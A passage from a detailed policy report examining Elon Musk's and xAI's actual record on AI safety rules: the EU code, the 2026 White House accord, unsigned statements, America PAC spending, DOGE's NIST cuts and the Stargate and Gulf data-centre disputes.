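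xAI announced its decision on 31 July 2025, two days before the Act's duties for these models began to apply. It said that part of the Act and code "promotes AI safety", but that other parts were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions were "clearly over-reach". The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which quoted the statement, described xAI's support as reluctant. Google also had complaints about the AI Act, and signed all three chapters anyway.

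The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. xAI is listed separately, with a note that it must demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright through "alternative adequate means". Meta refused to sign any of the code.

xAI probably had both principled and commercial reasons for its choice. The chapter it accepted covers catastrophic risks. The copyright chapter might well have been more expensive for xAI than a promise to test for biological weapons, because developers train models on enormous amounts of text and images, much of it under copyright.

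Signing added little to xAI's obligations, because the Act's safety duties apply to it either way. The Commission can fine companies that breach those duties up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signing gave xAI a simpler way to show that it complies with a law it could avoid only by leaving the European market. It is still some evidence that the company could accept the safety rules, since a large developer could reject the whole code, as Meta did.

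### The White House accord

Musk's most recent signature is on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. He signed it on 29 September 2026 alongside Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI. It came after a summer in which AI agents had broken into the systems of outside organisations. The text fits on one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

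1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. It pays particular attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensures that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
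4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the whole arrangement and receives the reports.

The accord has no penalties. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that it created no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* explained that it sets up no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. The companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Zuckerberg, however, said that the multiple layers of audits and reviews should give people more confidence in the technology.

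Like SB 1047, the accord relies on internal safety procedures and outside audits, and addresses weapons and cyberattacks. But under SB 1047 a state official could have sued xAI, and employees who reported problems would have had legal protection. Under the accord, if xAI hired a weak auditor or ignored a good one, any legal consequences would probably come from some other law. Its signatories agreed only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Musk has thus signed a statement that these controls are "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone", without asking any government to require them.

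Companies have made promises like this before. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a law firm's briefing, compares the accord with the voluntary commitments that President Joe Biden obtained from AI companies in July and September 2023. xAI did not join those, but it was very new then, so its absence may not mean much. The lawyers also point out that some of the accord's ideas are already law in certain states, and that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would include independent evaluation of models.

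The administration followed up on 3 December, when its officials met representatives of the six signatories. SpaceX attended as xAI's owner. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have the board committee meet by that January date, according to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These dates make the accord easier to check than the Seoul promises, because outsiders will be able to see whether xAI has named an auditor. It will be harder to tell how much the auditor sees, or whether a committee of SpaceX's board would overrule Musk, who controls the company.

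xAI had little to lose by signing. Its main American competitors made the same promises on the same day, so it gave up no advantage to them, and refusing would have embarrassed Trump in front of the cameras. The one unusual risk is antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors. Crowell & Moring warn that regular meetings to set standards could be challenged under it, and say that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Musk seems to have been at least as interested in the new name as in the audits, since his post that day, which The Western Journal reproduced, consisted of the words "Super Intelligence" and a link.

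### What he has not signed

Musk did not sign some of the best-known statements about the risk he describes. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei, Hinton and Bengio signed it, but Musk did not. This is not strong evidence that he disagreed, because he had said much the same in public many times, and two months later xAI named the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, as an adviser.

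It is more telling that Musk did not sign the superintelligence statement of October 2025. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter he signed in 2023, now asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely and strong public support for building it. Bannon signed, as did Hinton and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The ban would have stopped xAI from doing what it was openly trying to do, whereas in 2023 Musk's company was too far behind for a pause to affect it. He might also have thought a ban unworkable, or likely to help China, so the missing signature does not prove that money was the reason. But the pattern is what one would expect if he supported limits until they applied to him, and SB 1047 is the main evidence against that explanation.

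Musk also does not appear to have signed the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", although he posted two months later that he agreed with Amodei's similarly titled essay.

He also seems to have taken no public position on the two main state laws that came after SB 1047. Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor to the vetoed bill, in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to hire auditors. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. Anyone who wanted SB 1047 should have found SB 53 easy to accept, and Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only lukewarm support, endorsed it. Musk comments on many subjects but not on every state bill, so his silence alone is weak evidence. It looks somewhat worse given that xAI later sued over other state AI laws.

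### How binding each commitment was

The table ranks the five texts by how firmly each would have bound xAI if it had taken effect as written. SB 1047 comes first, although it never became law. Only the EU chapter is connected to a law now in force.

| Text | Support from Musk or xAI | Consequence for xAI of breaking it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, August 2024 | Musk endorsed it in a post | Lawsuits by the state, with penalties based on the cost of training | Newsom vetoed it |
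| EU code, Safety and Security chapter, July 2025 | xAI signed this chapter and refused the other two | None under the code itself, but the EU can fine breaches of the AI Act | xAI must show compliance on transparency and copyright in other ways |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Musk signed | No legal penalty, though the White House has announced dates | Auditor due by 31 December 2026 |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | xAI signed | None, and xAI sets its own limits | xAI owed the public a safety plan |
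| Pause letter, March 2023 | Musk signed | None | No major lab paused |

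## What his election money bought: America PAC in 2024 and 2026

Musk spent more than $775 million on the 2024 and 2026 American elections. Nearly all of it went to super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give money to candidates. He founded his own, America PAC, in 2024. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) publishes who gave to each committee, how much they gave, and which candidates the committee spent money to help or defeat, so it's possible to check whether any of Musk's money had to do with AI.

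### Doors, mail and a petition

Musk had made only modest political donations before the 2024 election, Fortune (2024) reported. He then gave $291.5 million in a single cycle, most of it to help elect Trump, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). America PAC spent more than $260 million.

Much of this money paid for door-to-door canvassing. America PAC has said it reached more than 10 million doors across more than half a dozen swing states, according to Axios' *Musk plans massive push for GOP in midterms* (2026). The PAC also paid for mail and digital advertising. Super PACs normally may not coordinate their spending with candidates, but the FEC made an exception for canvassing in March 2024, so Trump's campaign could leave much of its field work to Musk. According to Fortune (2024), this might change how presidential campaigns operate, because they had long assumed they needed full control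 of their canvassers.

America PAC's best-known expense was a petition asking registered voters in swing states to support the First and Second Amendments, which protect free speech and the right to bear arms. The PAC paid people for referring other signers, and from 19 October it gave $1 million a day to someone who had signed. Philadelphia's district attorney sued, calling this an illegal lottery. Musk's lawyers replied that the PAC chose the winners itself rather than drawing them at random, and a judge let the payments continue.

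It is hard to say how many votes Musk's spending won. Trump carried all seven swing states, but on average he gained less ground there than he did nationally, which one would not expect if Musk's canvassers had decided the election. But the Democrats also campaigned hardest in those states, and may have cancelled out gains from Musk's money. No published study seems to have separated the two effects.

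Neither the petition nor the principles America PAC advertised (secure borders, sensible spending, safe cities, a fair justice system, free speech and self-protection) mentioned AI. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Musk paid to elect a candidate who had promised less AI oversight in the same summer that he asked California for more. He probably cared more about other issues, such as immigration and what he considered censorship.

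### The break with Trump

Musk left the government at the end of May 2025 and soon attacked Trump's main tax and spending bill. He called it a "disgusting abomination" and, as quoted in El Cronista's *Elon Musk is back* (2026), an "outrageous, pork-filled Congressional spending bill". According to Axios, Trump had also angered Musk by withdrawing the nomination of Musk's ally Jared Isaacman to run NASA. Musk publicised Trump's ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and threatened to found a third party and back challengers to Republican members of Congress.

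The bill he was attacking would also have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Musk had endorsed one such law less than a year earlier. He was denouncing the bill almost daily and no longer had a friendship with Trump to protect, so he could easily have criticized the ban too, but he doesn't seem to have done so. The objections that Axios and El Cronista report concern spending and Isaacman, and no remark of his about the ban has become widely known.

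Musk's silence on a state bill usually proves little, but his silence on the ban is more informative because he was already talking about the bill that contained it. He might have overlooked the ban at first. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman, said in early June that she had voted for the bill without knowing the ban was in it. But newspapers covered the ban for the rest of the month, and it would have applied to laws governing Musk's company. He probably either welcomed it or minded it much less than the deficit.

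Despite his threats, Musk gave $5 million each to three Republican super PACs on 27 June, while the ban was still in the bill, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *Elon Musk Becomes Top Donor to GOP Super PACs* (2025). One was Trump's MAGA Inc., and the other two were the Senate Leadership Fund and the Congressional Leadership Fund, which work to elect Republicans to the Senate and House. The Senate removed the ban four days later. In July Musk announced his "America Party", which never got going.

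Musk donated money to keep Republicans in Congress about a week before he announced a party to run against them. The public learned of the donations only when the committees filed their reports at the end of July. The donations were a better guide to what he would do next than his posts were.

### The dinner with Vance

Trump and Musk spoke in September 2025 at a memorial service for the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. In November, Vice President J.D. Vance helped arrange a dinner at his official residence. The guests included Musk, Trump's chief of staff Susie Wiles, and Jared Birchall, who manages much of Musk's political giving. Soon afterwards, Musk sent large cheques to help Republicans in the 2026 congressional midterms.

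The administration was then renewing its attack on state AI laws. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reported that Trump had asked Congress to ban such laws and that his staff were drafting an order that would have the Justice Department sue states. Josh Hawley and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, objected in public. Axios' account of the dinner does not mention AI, and the timing could easily be a coincidence. Still, Trump's position on AI rules didn't stop Musk from coming back.

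### The 2026 total

Musk said in May 2025 that he would do "a lot less" political spending. By the end of June 2026, he had given at least $90 million for the midterms, according to *Money usually wins elections* (Lake, 2026). He gave another $276 million between July and September.

Reporters have published several totals.

- About $250 million is the figure Rediff (2026) attributes to NBC News. It refers to support for congressional candidates, and is much too low as a total.
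- $445 million comes from federal filings that stop at 14 October.
- $474 million was the New York Times' count, which included tax and state records, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Jokes About 'Election-Interfering Space Lasers'* explains.
- $486 million is Bloomberg's count from federal filings in early December, which Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026) quoted.

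The last figure is the best available, though it may still rise slightly. The largest amounts in the table come from the full Bloomberg article, which Hindustan Times published as *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026). The two smaller amounts come from Mesa's *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* (2026).

| Recipient | Amount from Musk | Main purpose |
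|---|---|---|
| America PAC | $257 million since 2025 | Turning out Republican voters |
| Senate Leadership Fund | $168 million | Almost all for the Senate race in Texas |
| Congressional Leadership Fund | $30 million by 14 October | Republicans in the House |
| Lone Star Liberty PAC | $10 million | The Senate race in Texas |
| A super PAC for Nate Morris | $10 million | A Senate candidate in Kentucky, who dropped out |

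America PAC again concentrated on reaching voters directly. From August to mid-October it spent $43.2 million on canvassing and $8.8 million on digital media and text messages, Allison and Hull reported.

Musk put the most money, at least $215 million, behind Ken Paxton, the Republican attorney general of Texas, who ran for the Senate against James Talarico, a Democratic state legislator. Musk gave the Senate Leadership Fund $75 million on 9 September and $83 million on 23 September. The fund passed each sum to an affiliate, Texas PAC, the next day, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Pours Another $76.7M Into GOP Midterm Push* (2026).

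Paxton lost by about 55 percent to 43, in a state that Trump had carried by double digits. Democrats took both houses of Congress. Two of the 40 candidates Musk supported with at least $100,000 won. Musk said at a New York Times conference later that month, "If I could rewind the clock, I would have spent less money."

His money was probably more useful than that record suggests. America PAC chose close races, and Democrats were likely to win most of those in a good year for their party. Some of his candidates might have lost by more without him. Lake quotes campaign professionals who think money helps a strong campaign but can't rescue a weak one, and Paxton had a history of scandals, including an impeachment. In Texas the money may even have hurt Paxton, since Talarico ran advertisements accusing Musk of trying to buy a senator.

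### Whether America PAC chose candidates for their views on AI

America PAC said it was campaigning in 2026 because a Democratic victory risked making America "a socialist, woke and borderless country". Some households in New York's Hudson Valley received America PAC door hangers headed "The Socialist Left is Destroying America", which pictured the local Democratic candidate beside Bernie Sanders and other left-wing politicians. Reporters covered Musk's spending closely in both elections but have not described any America PAC advertisement, pledge or candidate questionnaire about AI policy.

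The wording of advertisements is a poor test, however, because groups that exist to influence AI policy also avoid mentioning AI in their advertisements. The Texas Tribune (2026) described a commercial that praised Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for the House, as a "MAGA warrior" and never mentioned AI. The group that paid for it belongs to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that opposes state AI laws. Gober was previously the chief lawyer for Musk's super PAC, but this connection doesn't show that Musk shares the network's aims or gave it money.

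America PAC's choice of candidates is a better test of Musk's motives. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reported that Leading the Future spent more than $300,000 to help Jared Moskowitz, a Democratic congressman from Florida, in his primary. America PAC spent about $10,000 against him, according to Spotlight PA (2026). Moskowitz would have been a strange target if Musk had been buying votes against AI regulation. The sum is tiny by Musk's standards, but it fits the rest of his spending, which opposed Democrats whatever they thought about AI.

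Musk may instead have chosen politicians who could help his companies. The Standard (2026) pointed out that America PAC's first beneficiaries included members of the Senate Appropriations Committee, which controls money for SpaceX's government contracts, and of the committees that oversee the Pentagon. But these committees are large, and the candidates were also in close races that Republicans needed to win. El Cronista reported that America PAC's choices largely matched MAGA Inc.'s, which suggests that party strategy explains most of them.

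Musk's election comments came closest to AI in a joking post about data centres in space. Berkowitz (2026), in *Musk laughs off election drubbing with space lasers joke*, read the post as a reference to Gina Hinojosa's victory over Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas. Hinojosa had called for a moratorium on new data centre approvals, and Musk had given Abbott about $5.5 million. In this race, his donations did fit xAI's interest in building data centres, but Tesla and SpaceX also have their headquarters in Texas, and he had many other reasons to want a friendly governor.

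### Groups that spent money on AI policy

Two networks in the 2026 elections did exist to influence AI policy. Leading the Future, founded in August 2025, wants a single light set of federal rules to replace state laws. It and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by the following spring, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. Its opponent, Public First, is led by two former members of Congress, one from each party. Its central nonprofit, Public First Action, wants states to keep their power to regulate AI. It also wants legal protection for employees who expose dangerous conduct, and a requirement that developers of advanced AI tell the authorities in advance what they are doing.

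According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), Public First spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million. Their main battle was a Democratic congressional primary in New York City. Public First spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, the state legislator behind New York's RAISE Act, and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, and he lost. In the general election, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. Some of its winners were also doubtful gains. It spent more than $2 million to help Byron Donalds become governor of Florida, and he then backed state AI rules.

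Musk is not among the named donors to either side. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) lists Leading the Future's largest donors as Andreessen Horowitz, its two founders, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife. Public First's donors include Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given millions more to the associated nonprofit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections. Both networks have nonprofit arms that need not disclose their donors, so Musk could have given secretly, but there is no sign that he did.

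Musk's absence from Leading the Future is weak evidence of what he thinks of its aims, because he was suing Brockman throughout this period and is unlikely to have wanted to share a cause with him. His absence from Public First is more revealing, because that network is much closer than Leading the Future to the position he took when he endorsed SB 1047. A quarter of the $486 million he gave would have matched everything both networks spent. If extinction had been among his leading political concerns in 2026, Public First was an obvious place to spend money on it.

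Musk may have had innocent reasons, such as thinking that the laws Public First supported were badly designed, or that any help for Democrats would lead to investigations of DOGE and his companies. But he could have avoided helping Democrats by asking Public First to spend his money through its super PAC that supports only Republicans. At the least, he was much more willing to pay for a Republican majority than for stricter AI rules.

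### What he may have asked for in private

Donation records can't show whether Musk asked for anything in return, because an explicit trade of money for an official decision would be a crime and nobody would report it. A donor this large may not need to ask. Christopher Lee, a former Democratic campaign official, told Lake that money "puts you in the room", and Musk had that kind of access several times in 2026. He discussed with Trump's team how he could help in the midterms, and in August he met House Speaker Mike Johnson, who declined to describe the conversation in detail.

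If Musk used that access to ask for AI safety rules, he did not make his donations conditional on getting them. He gave more while the administration was trying to override state AI laws. It is equally possible that he asked for fewer rules, or that AI hardly came up.

During her campaign, Hinojosa went to court for more than 1,000 pages of unredacted communications between Musk and the office of Abbott, one of the politicians he funded. A judge ruled in her favour in October, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold.

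## His months in government: DOGE and AI policy, January to May 2025

Musk held a White House job from January to May 2025. If he wanted the federal government to be careful with AI, this was his best chance so far to argue for it. Several people predicted beforehand what he would do, which makes their forecasts a useful check.

### The forecasts of November 2024

About a week after the election, Bloomberg technology columnist Parmy Olson asked Max Tegmark, in an onstage interview at the Web Summit in Lisbon, whether Musk's fears might lead Trump to adopt stricter AI policies. "I hope so," Tegmark replied, according to Nextgov's *What Trump 2.0 means for tech and AI regulation* (2024). He thought politicians would be easy to persuade because they already dislike the idea of machines replacing and dominating them, and only need to learn that it could happen. He hoped Musk would convince Trump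 that it was against America's security interests for an American company to build something it could not control.

Tegmark was more guarded in an interview for *Elon Musk could calm the AI arms race* (Davies, 2024). He said Republicans instinctively oppose all regulation, and that it would make "a big difference" whether Trump listened to them or to Musk. He took Musk's support for SB 1047 as a sign that Musk was serious. Trump's promise to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI didn't bother him much, because he considered the order "quite weak regulation".

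In a column that month, Olson made a firmer prediction. If Trump repealed Biden's order, she expected him to replace it with "something that doesn't look too different", which would still require companies to run safety checks. Her argument was mostly that Musk put ideology and ego ahead of money, as he had when he bought Twitter and its value collapsed. She also pointed out that looser rules would help his competitors as much as xAI. Tibebu (2024), in *How Elon Musk’s Influence Could Shift US AI Regulation*, was less confident and thought Musk might push for either policy cuts or safety standards.

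Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. That alone is weak evidence about Musk because experts already agreed that Trump would do it, as Fortune (2024) reported just after the election. What followed is better evidence. Trump issued no fuller order on AI oversight for more than 16 months, according to The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI*.

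The order Trump finally signed, on 2 June 2026, does involve safety checks. AI companies can give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system* (2026). The National Security Agency runs classified tests of what the models can do. The law firm Ropes & Gray's briefing *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes this as the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release. But companies can decline to take part. According to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026), Trump had been due to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders.

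Olson was therefore wrong about the timing and wrong that the checks would be compulsory. She was right that some form of testing would return, but Musk had been out of government for a year by then, so this hardly supports her explanation for its return. Tegmark's forecast is harder to judge because it depended on whom Trump listened to. Trump didn't follow any advice to be cautious in those months, but he may have ignored Musk or never heard such advice from him.

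### What DOGE was, and what Musk's job was

Trump set up the Department of Government Efficiency by executive order on 20 January 2025. It was not a legal department, which only Congress can create. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (2025), renamed an existing technology office, the United States Digital Service, as the United States DOGE Service. Its administrator would report to the White House chief of staff and also head a temporary organisation due to close on 4 July 2026.

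The executive order that established DOGE required each federal agency to form a DOGE team of at least four people, typically a leader, an engineer, a human resources specialist and a lawyer. Agency heads had to give DOGE access to all their unclassified records and computer systems, as far as the law allowed. The order's stated purpose was to modernise federal technology and make the government more efficient. It gave DOGE no role in deciding how to regulate AI.

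Musk's position was less clear. Trump's transition team had announced that he "will lead" DOGE (Fortune, 2025). But Joshua Fisher, director of the White House's Office of Administration, told a federal court under penalty of perjury that Musk was neither DOGE's administrator nor one of its employees (*Declaration of Joshua Fisher*, 2025). Fisher described him as a senior adviser to the president with "no actual or formal authority to make government decisions himself". On paper, Musk could only advise Trump and pass on Trump's instructions.

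The administration had a good reason to describe his job this way, because several states were suing Musk, arguing that he was using powers the Constitution reserves for Senate-confirmed officials. Fowler (2025), reporting for NPR, contrasted the declaration with Musk's habit of saying "we" when discussing DOGE's actions. The declaration is probably accurate about his legal powers but a poor guide to his influence.

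Musk was a "special government employee", a temporary status limited to 130 days of work in a year, so he could keep running xAI while he advised Trump. But federal law generally bars such employees from official matters that affect their own finances, which gives him a possible excuse for keeping out of AI policy. Before he took the job, Axios warned that any part he played in AI decisions would be "deeply compromised by conflicts of interest".

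### The cuts at NIST

DOGE's work touched on AI safety most directly through staff cuts at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency in the Commerce Department. NIST housed the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had created to study the risks of advanced models. The largest AI developers cooperated with the institute voluntarily. xAI and Tesla had not signed up, according to Fortune (2025).

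On 19 February 2025, Axios reported that all of NIST's probationary employees were expecting to lose their jobs, and that the cuts would leave the institute "gutted". Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) put the number at up to about 500 of its roughly 3,400 staff, but said officials had not yet settled the final scope.

The institute was vulnerable because it was new. Most of its employees were probationary, a status that mostly applies to people the government has recently hired, transferred or promoted. The government can dismiss them much more easily than other staff. In *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025), Axios could not tell whether the administration was targeting the institute's employees because of their work or because they were the easiest people to fire.

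The second explanation seems more likely. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025) points to a memo from the government's personnel office, issued on Trump's first day, that suggested agencies in general consider firing probationary employees. DOGE targeted these employees across the government. Musk had also cut about three quarters of Twitter's staff, and New York Times reporter Kate Conger had said at the Web Summit that he would treat those cuts as a model for Washington, according to Nextgov. Such a crude method would have hit a new AI safety office regardless of anyone's views on AI safety.

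NIST fired far fewer employees than people had feared. On 3 March it fired 73 probationary employees, according to Axios (2025). Of these, 42 worked in the offices that handle federal subsidies for making computer chips, and none were technical staff. Somebody may have decided to protect the researchers, though it isn't clear who. Many more people left later. APS News (2026) counted more than 700 departures in 2025, including voluntary ones, which would be about a fifth of NIST's workforce. A court eventually ruled that the government's mass firings of probationary employees were illegal, but many of those fired never got their jobs back.

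None of these counts lists the institute separately from the rest of NIST, so it's hard to say how much of its ability to test models the institute lost. The administration's change of policy may have mattered more than the firings. In February, Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety", and the institute's staff were not invited. In June, just after Musk left, the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the institute's name and called it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

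Musk bears some responsibility for endangering the institute, since he was in effect running the campaign of cuts, though there is no good evidence that he singled it out. He believes AI might kill everyone, and he was unusually well placed to ask DOGE to leave one small office alone. Perhaps he did, since the technical staff survived the March firings, but no one describing those firings has credited him with it.

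### An AI tool for deleting regulations

DOGE also used AI in its own work. Its most ambitious known project was a program for choosing which federal regulations to delete. Trump had given DOGE a role in deregulation on 19 February 2025, while Musk was still in office, through an order described in Ballotpedia's *Ensuring Lawful Governance and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency" Deregulatory Initiative* (2025). The program became public in July, when the Washington Post obtained a DOGE presentation dated 1 July, a month after Musk left.

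According to the presentation, the "DOGE AI Deregulation Decision Tool" would review about 200,000 regulations and identify those the law no longer required. Marginal Revolution's *Claims about DOGE and AI* (2025) quotes the Post's report that DOGE expected to remove about 100,000 of them by 20 January 2026, the first anniversary of Trump's inauguration. The software would do most of the selecting, with some staff feedback. The National CIO Review's *Federal Deregulation Accelerates with DOGE’s New AI-Powered System* reports that agencies were to finish their reviews by 1 September 2025 and that DOGE estimated the repeals could save up to $3.3 trillion a year.

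Two agencies had already tried the tool. DOGE said it had completed decisions on 1,083 sections of regulations at the Department of Housing and Urban Development in under two weeks. At the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates banks and lenders, it had supposedly written "100% of deregulations". The Jackpot's *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations* repeats both claims from the Post. According to WJBC, an Illinois radio station, housing department employees confirmed to the Post that the agency had recently used AI in its reviews.

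These figures deserve some scepticism because DOGE presented them while promoting its own product. The savings would equal about a tenth of the American economy, and the estimate that half of all regulations could go exactly matches DOGE's target. The White House said only that it was exploring "all options", according to E&E News' *Trump team eyes deep reg cuts with help from AI*, and had not formally endorsed the whole plan. Even after a rule is selected for deletion, an agency usually has to publish a proposal and consider public comments before repealing it.

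The tool has little to do with extinction. A language model that misreads a statute might remove a useful protection, but that doesn't threaten human survival. The tool is better evidence of the attitude of the engineers who came into government with Musk. They were willing to let software make a first judgement on tens of thousands of legal questions, at a speed that left little time for anyone to check the answers. It isn't known how much Musk was involved in the design.

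### Stargate and the Gulf data centre

On two occasions Musk did intervene over AI while he was in office, and both involved OpenAI.

The day after the inauguration, Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years, beginning with $100 billion. That night Musk posted, "They don’t actually have the money," and early the next morning he added that SoftBank had "well under $10B secured", according to The Washington Times (2025).

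Altman replied that this was wrong and that he hoped Musk would "mostly" put the country first in his new role. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said Americans should take the word of Trump and the chief executives. Trump's staff were reportedly furious. When a reporter asked Trump whether the criticism upset him, he said it did not and explained, "He hates one of the people in the deal." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *President Trump shrugs off Elon Musk’s criticism of $500 billion Stargate plan*, took that person to be Altman.

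Two years earlier, Musk had signed a letter against racing to build more powerful AI. Stargate was a plan to do so on an enormous scale, but he complained that OpenAI's partners couldn't afford it rather than warning that it was dangerous.

The second dispute, in May, concerned a huge group of data centres planned for Abu Dhabi, with up to five gigawatts of computing capacity. G42, an AI company controlled by the brother of the United Arab Emirates' president, had chosen OpenAI for the first site. In *Elon Musk Tried to Block Sam Altman's Big AI Deal*, a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources, Mattioli, Dawsey and Brown write that Musk told G42 officials on a call that Trump would never approve the plan unless it included xAI. Musk had learned shortly before Trump's Gulf tour that Altman was going, and decided to go too.

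Trump and his officials reviewed the terms after Musk complained, then went ahead with the deal. The companies announced it on 22 May, a week later than planned. Aides had discussed how to calm Musk down, because Trump and Sacks wanted to announce the deal before the trip ended. A senior White House official gave a kinder version, saying that Musk had raised concerns about "fairness for all AI companies". *Musk-Altman AI rivalry is complicating Trump's dealmaking in Middle East* (2025), Newsio's copy of a CNBC report, also cites a source who said that Musk tried to get xAI included and that the dispute delayed the announcement. The two news organisations may have spoken to some of the same people, but the White House official also confirmed that Musk objected.

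The wider Gulf agreement allowed the Emirates to buy up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, which the Biden administration had restricted. Someone worried about losing control of AI might well have opposed sending so much computing power abroad. As far as anyone has reported, Musk wanted a share of that computing power. Mattioli and colleagues noted that xAI was on a shortlist of companies with conditional approval to buy most of the chips.

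The episode also undermines the legal excuse for his silence on AI policy. If he had been avoiding AI because of his stake in xAI, he should have stayed out of this above all.

### Whether he had influence and did not use it

Around the time of the inauguration, Transformer, a publication about AI policy, found that Musk did not appear to have posted about AI policy since the election. This covers only his posts over about two and a half months, and he may have discussed it with Trump in private. But he was posting constantly on other subjects during those months, when Trump was choosing the people who would run AI policy.

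Those people mostly disagreed with Musk's position on SB 1047. Besides Sacks, they included Sriram Krishnan, an AI policy adviser who came from Andreessen Horowitz, which had campaigned against the bill. Michael Kratsios, who took over the White House science office, had close ties to the investor Peter Thiel, another AI safety sceptic. Andreessen himself was reportedly helping to choose staff across the administration. No reporting on these appointments suggests that Musk objected to them or proposed anyone more cautious.

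Olson reversed her earlier judgement within days of Trump taking office. In *Musk's abrupt silence on AI concerns is deafening*, she pointed out that Musk had said nothing about the repeal of Biden's order, and concluded that he cared more about political capital and his business interests. She also wrote, wrongly, that he had been quiet about Stargate. He had publicly attacked its funding, though he had been quiet about its dangers.

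One explanation is that Musk had little influence on AI policy. Trump had promised to revoke Biden's order before Musk joined him, Sacks had the AI job, and Musk lost both of his known fights over AI. This fits the evidence reasonably well, but it doesn't explain why he chose those fights. He told a foreign company that the president would reject its deal, which suggests he thought he could change the outcome. He also had some effect, since Trump's officials reopened the terms and the announcement slipped by a week.

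The other explanation is that he had influence and used it for other things. Transformer favoured this explanation, arguing that his success with DOGE made it unlikely that his power was exaggerated, and that other priorities had probably taken his attention. Speaking up might not have done him much harm, either. The article cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 76 percent of Republicans preferred Musk's views on AI policy to Andreessen's. The institute favours stricter AI rules, and the answers probably depended a lot on how it described each man's views, but the poll suggests that Republican voters would not have punished him for asking for caution.

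The second explanation seems closer to the truth, but distraction can't be the only reason, because he found time for AI whenever OpenAI was about to win something. He may have argued for safety privately and lost. But White House officials talked freely to reporters about his anger over Stargate and the Gulf deal. A serious argument about extinction would probably have leaked too, though a quiet word with Trump might not have.

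It is much harder to know what he could have achieved. He probably couldn't have saved Biden's order. Smaller requests would have had a better chance, such as a more cautious person on Sacks's staff or a public commitment to keep the AI Safety Institute. Trump owed him a great deal in early 2025, and neither request would have required much of Trump.

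## What he and xAI have done against AI rules: lawsuits and reported lobbying

Musk may have kept quiet about AI policy while he worked at the White House, but xAI has since fought AI rules openly. It has sued at least two states over their AI laws, and those two cases are unresolved. Several news organisations also reported that in May 2026 Musk helped talk Trump out of signing an order on testing advanced models. Musk denies this.

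### The suit against Colorado

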